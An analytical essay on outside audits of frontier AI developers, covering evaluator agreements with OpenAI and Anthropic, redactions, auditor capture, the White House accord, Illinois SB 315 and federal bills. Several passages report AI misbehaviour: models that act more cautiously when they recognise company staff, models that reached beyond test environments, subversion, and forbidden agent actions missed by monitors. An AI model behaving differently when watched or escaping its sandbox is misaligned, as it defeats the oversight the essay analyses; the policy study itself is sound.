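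Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, with a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case.

The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning before a training run. If no document records the warning and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish the story, though it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company a great deal of control over evidence about its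 own management, which often exists only in employees' memories.

Goodfire's work is harder to describe as an audit. The company will help OpenAI find and correct faults, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. Zvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined.

The three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Zvi agrees that the access falls far short of an employee's, and adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This omission is serious because Anthropic and Brundage's group both treat such checks as a central purpose of outside evaluation. But a narrow project can have advantages. Apollo has six people to examine four specific claims about subversion, while METR has six to cover all of Anthropic.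 OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so the terms of the next phase will be better evidence of whether it means to keep the promise.

### Getting too close to the company

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors come to see the staff as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards said the arrangement was likely to lead to "cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful than none. An evaluator who avoids close contact with staff may therefore learn very little.

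Companies could rotate evaluators, as Underwriters Laboratories did with its inspectors, but newcomers would take time to learn the internal tools. The study of supply-chain audits suggests that familiarity has a modest effect. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that METR was willing to offend a company that gave it access. But METR published the criticism only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so it is weak evidence of how those six people will write after sharing an office for a year.

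Anthropic compares outside evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that the bank can't dismiss, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can presumably replace them when an agreement ends.

### What redactions hide

METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic was an early test of the right to redact. It drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, under an arrangement separate from the embedded team's. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about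 risk. The redacted findings included the analysis of what might slow progress.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that heavy redaction makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redaction by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the details would speed up a dangerous race, but it applies to almost anything important about AI research, and it also suits a company with trade secrets to protect.

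Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. METR's right to object publicly should discourage the worst abuses, but readers still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then judge whether a redaction protected the public or only the company, without revealing anything to competitors.

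### Too few people, and models that notice

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. The security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab. They can still find important faults in the parts they reach, but readers may take their silence about the other parts as approval.

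Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in specialists from other firms, and Accenture could probably supply more staff than any nonprofit. Evaluators can also use AI to read documents, but the July inquiry showed how unreliable that can be. If an AI assistant overlooks half of the serious problems in a set of records, it still won't find the kinds of problem it never recognises by reading twice as many records.

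Evaluation is also difficult because models can respond differently to different people. In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models no longer show this and that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

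Chiodo proposes observing models when they don't detect that they are being monitored. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this because they can examine records of everyday use. If a model misbehaved in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions but never in a test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. A random sample of 30,000 ordinary sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the reviewer recognised only half of such cases, the chance of finding one would fall to 78%.

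Steinhardt objects that sampling doesn't let evaluators anticipate problems. This matters most for a new model with abilities that nobody has used yet. Evaluators therefore need evidence from both tests and actual use. Apollo plans to combine them at OpenAI by trying to provoke subversion in tests and checking whether models have attempted it during internal use.

### Towards common rules

Anthropic said in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The evaluators have begun to write some. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, according to Brundage and colleagues. It covers access terms and evaluators' independence. Under AEF-1, payment can't depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.

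Accenture could meet the disclosure rule by describing its business with Anthropic, even though it fails the stricter test in the researchers' letter. Disclosure helps careful readers discount a suspiciously favorable report, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's motive for writing one.

The day before Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. It also wants outside researchers to have about as much access to code and computing systems as an employee studying the same questions. Apollo's terms at OpenAI meet some of these demands, since Apollo will state in its reports what it couldn't assess. But OpenAI chooses the interviewees, which makes private interviews less useful.

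Some technical standards are also emerging. MINT describes new evaluations in which the developer can't see the test questions. Google DeepMind researchers say this will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. An evaluator can also reuse the hidden questions on the next model. Brundage and colleagues report a similar trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

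The AI Assurance Levels could become a common way to compare this work, but current arrangements don't fit them neatly. METR's access at Anthropic goes beyond AAL-1, and METR already meets the requirement, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3, that funding come from somebody other than the audited company. But AAL-3 also requires the authority to examine any system, which METR lacks as long as the model architecture is off limits. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to AAL-1 in length, but Transluce can study internal tests that many AAL-1 auditors would never see. An evaluator that published a single grade would still have to explain these differences.

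Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Developers would then have much less reason to withhold an embarrassing record, because doing so would worsen the auditor's conclusions rather than just leave a gap in the report, as it may now.

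## The White House accord and Illinois SB 315: audits promised and audits required

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access under contracts they negotiated themselves. Two public documents from 2026 extend similar outside review to a wider group of American developers. Six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, and an Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual audits from 2028.

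### Six companies and a one-page accord

President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI. The text fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and commits each company to four layers of control:

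1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

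Infosecurity Magazine reports that the clause about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

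No law currently requires the companies to do any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Meta may have signed the accord because it is voluntary. It had earlier refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to meet legal duties.

The accord contained no dates, so on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that minimum internal standards for the controls will follow by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold the first board committee review by then.

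The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check compliance with. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably meet the December deadline with evaluators they already have, so the other companies have more to do.

### What the signatories did not define

Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A company could keep its commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December, asking it one narrow question, receiving the answer in 2028 and showing it only to the board.

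Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep a promise to hire an outside auditor but get audits of very different quality. One might give six specialists months of access and the right to publish, while the other might pay a consulting firm for a two-week review of safety policies that the firm had helped to write.

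Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, including those for AIUC-1. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, outside review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would suit an established firm that already holds accreditations and could exclude a specialist nonprofit that doesn't. But her main complaint is easy to confirm from the accord's text, and she concedes that experience in assurance doesn't automatically qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system.

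A company that ignored the accord might still get into legal trouble. California has sued OpenAI, claiming that it misled the public about safety, and a state could try the same argument against a signatory that advertised an independent audit and never had one. But it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise when the promise is vague.

### What Illinois requires

SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing basic information with the state's emergency management agency. The audits and several other duties begin a year later. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety plans and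 report incidents, but Illinois is the first state to also require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The audit rule applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500m in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would probably all qualify. Nvidia signed the accord mainly as a chip supplier, and SB 315 would cover it only if it trained a model above the computing threshold itself. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the law applies to any such developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based.

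The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1bn of property. The $500m loss in the earlier example would be too small to count. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

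From 2028, each covered developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models that only its employees use.

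An outside auditor then checks each year whether the developer has complied. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers owning shares in the client, but it's less clear whether it covers earning large fees from selling the client's products, as Accenture does with Claude.

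The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants either would have to argue that it is part of the necessary access.

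The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and advice on how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information it used
- the names of those involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may keep these redactions. The law therefore doesn't guarantee officials the full report that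 Brundage and colleagues wanted some regulators to see. It also doesn't let the auditor publicly object to redactions, which METR's agreement with Anthropic allows.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. A developer that skips the audit, withholds the report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. For a company with $10bn in annual revenue, a $3m penalty is 0.03% of that revenue. The first penalty could be less than the cost of the audit, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough one costs $1m or more.

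Embarrassment may deter developers more than the fines do. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so anyone will be able to see whose report is missing. New York's hiring law had no such list, so a missing audit there didn't show that an employer had broken the law.

### Auditing a developer against its own plan

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement on an unchecked promise, but a SOC 2 report offers the same thing, and the developer writes most of the criteria.

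Suppose two developers test whether their new models help untrained people with laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon. In its framework, the first developer says it will delay any model that raises these people's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The second says in its framework that it will delay a model if its managers consider the increase "material".

The first developer's model raises the success rate by 11 points, and the company releases it anyway. The auditor must report a deviation, and the attorney general can seek a fine. The second developer's model raises the rate by 30 points. Its managers meet, record their view that the increase isn't material, and release the model. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and held the meeting as its framework requires, so the developer with the more dangerous model gets the better report.

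The law thus gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking any precise promise they make. Publication limits this somewhat. Researchers and rivals can compare the frameworks, and a developer that weakens its own must publish the change within 30 days and justify it. A developer would have to justify replacing a 10-point limit with the word "material," for example, but not leaving out a limit from the start.

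The Act could support a deeper audit, because the part that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claims that the risk from its models is low, an auditor can hardly tell whether the claim is misleading without examining the evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. The second developer in the example might then have to show why a 30-point increase was harmless.

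Few auditors are likely to read their task so broadly. The Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the auditor has to judge only whether the developer "substantially complied". A broader audit would take longer, cost more and be more likely to upset the client, who can hire a different firm the next year.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test? | Each company for now; the signatories plan to develop standards together | Mostly the developer, through its published framework; the law lists the subjects but sets no pass mark |
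| Who pays the auditor? | Not stated, but the company hires the auditor | The developer, which also chooses the auditor; the fee can't depend on the result |
| What may the auditor see? | Not stated | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| What happens after a bad finding? | The company's own team and board committee should see that it fixes the problem; nobody has to tell the public or the government | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general can seek up to $1m, then $3m per violation |

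An unfavorable audit wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model under either the White House accord or SB 315. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict or withdraw a model, and several federal proposals would give American officials similar power.

### What Congress might require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first of these proposals. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that covered research, cybersecurity and jobs as well as safety. They later split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 23 July they introduced the safety provisions, including those for licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), as the FRONTIER Act.

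By early December, Trahan had revised FRONTIER without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, and two Democrats and a Republican in the House had released a draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October, but none of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Is a licence needed? | Who can block a model? |
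|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from the Great American AI Act draft | IVOs | The July version requires IVOs to have one | The federal government; in the July version, the commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The model itself needs approval before release | The federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff working inside the companies | No, because officials do the testing | The commerce secretary |
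| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | No | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The July version of FRONTIER comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which also sponsored California's SB 813, praised it for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and letting competing IVOs decide how to check compliance. The government could revoke the licence of an IVO whose work proved poor. California's law also licenses such bodies, but it doesn't set an outcome or require anyone to use them.

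That version is weak on what happens after a bad finding. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even if an IVO found that a developer's monitoring missed half of its agents' forbidden actions, the developer could argue that no catastrophe was imminent. Fathom itself wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps earlier.

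In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would test models against government standards, both before a company used them internally and before release. This would remove the problem of developers choosing their own examiners. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and the government would have to hire scarce experts away from companies that pay them more.

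Anthropic's draft keeps outside evaluators but requires very little of them. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The market for quick SOC 2 reports makes this prediction plausible, and SOC 2 auditors at least need an accountant's licence. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators.

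An evaluator's finding would carry little weight under that draft either. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving it on the market. A court hearing has some merit when officials want to shut down a company's main product, particularly if the company suspects them of political motives. But a court starting from scratch may act too slowly against a model that is already causing harm. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

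The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would both have displaced SB 315, so their weaker provisions would have become the national rule. The three bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in force. SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if that rule requires an equivalent independent audit. The accord almost certainly doesn't qualify, because it requires nothing.

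### Whether practice or law should come first

The accord's signatories treat law as a possible later step, after companies have tried the controls and agreed on standards. The EU had to postpone rules whose standards weren't ready, which gives this sequence some support.

Illinois could have the same problem. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which has a settled meaning in accounting but hardly any in frontier AI. The trade group Chamber of Progress called the audit rule "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The complaint is partly fair, since New York's hiring audits also suffered from a lack of agreed methods.

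Others accept an early law if it only requires disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 315 mostly follows this approach, since it specifies which subjects developers must address but lets them decide how. This flexibility makes the law durable, but it also allows a developer to pass the audit with a dangerous model.

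The opposite view is that companies won't develop demanding audits until a law makes them all buy one. Senator Schiff argues that there is "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for self-regulation to last, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. Suppose a thorough audit delays each new model by a month, and a developer loses $50m in sales for every month it falls behind its rivals. A developer that waits for its audit alone loses $50m, but if they all wait, nobody falls behind. Each might therefore refuse to go first and still welcome a rule that binds everyone.

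This could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Both already pay some of the cost of outside evaluation, and a law makes their competitors pay too. Their support also gave them influence. According to the local radio site Rewind 93.5, legislators responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying the auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of company secrets. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

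The order of events in 2026 doesn't settle whether voluntary practice follows law. OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework designed to match the laws of Illinois, California and New York on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, which suggests that it does. But METR had already examined four developers' internal agents that winter without any law requiring it, and Anthropic invited embedded evaluators in September after a summer of hacking incidents. By the time the six companies promised audits in the accord, most of them were facing compulsory ones in Illinois.

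Illinois alone will also create less demand for audits than supporters of early laws might hope. If five developers each bought a $1m audit every year, auditors would earn a total of $5m a year. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $200m a year in evaluation under a contract that no law required. SB 315 can make a reluctant developer accept an audit, but it probably can't generate enough revenue to support a new profession. Federal or foreign laws that cover more companies might generate enough.

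If voluntary practice comes before law, the audited companies write the standards, and lawmakers who later codify the accord could repeat its failure to define an "independent" auditor. The standards may also arrive too late. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing the law and the first audits, and if the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will grow more than twentyfold in that time. If law comes first, auditors may settle on whatever is easiest to check.

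Developers could use the time before 2028 to reduce both dangers. Levi and colleagues suggest that they run a trial audit before the law requires one. A company that hires an auditor under the accord this month could ask it to do a full Illinois audit in 2027, add tests of the models and publish the report. Illinois legislators could then see what their audit misses in time to amend the law, and members of Congress could judge whether evaluators need a licence. The accord allows all this, but it also allows a company to share the report only with its board.
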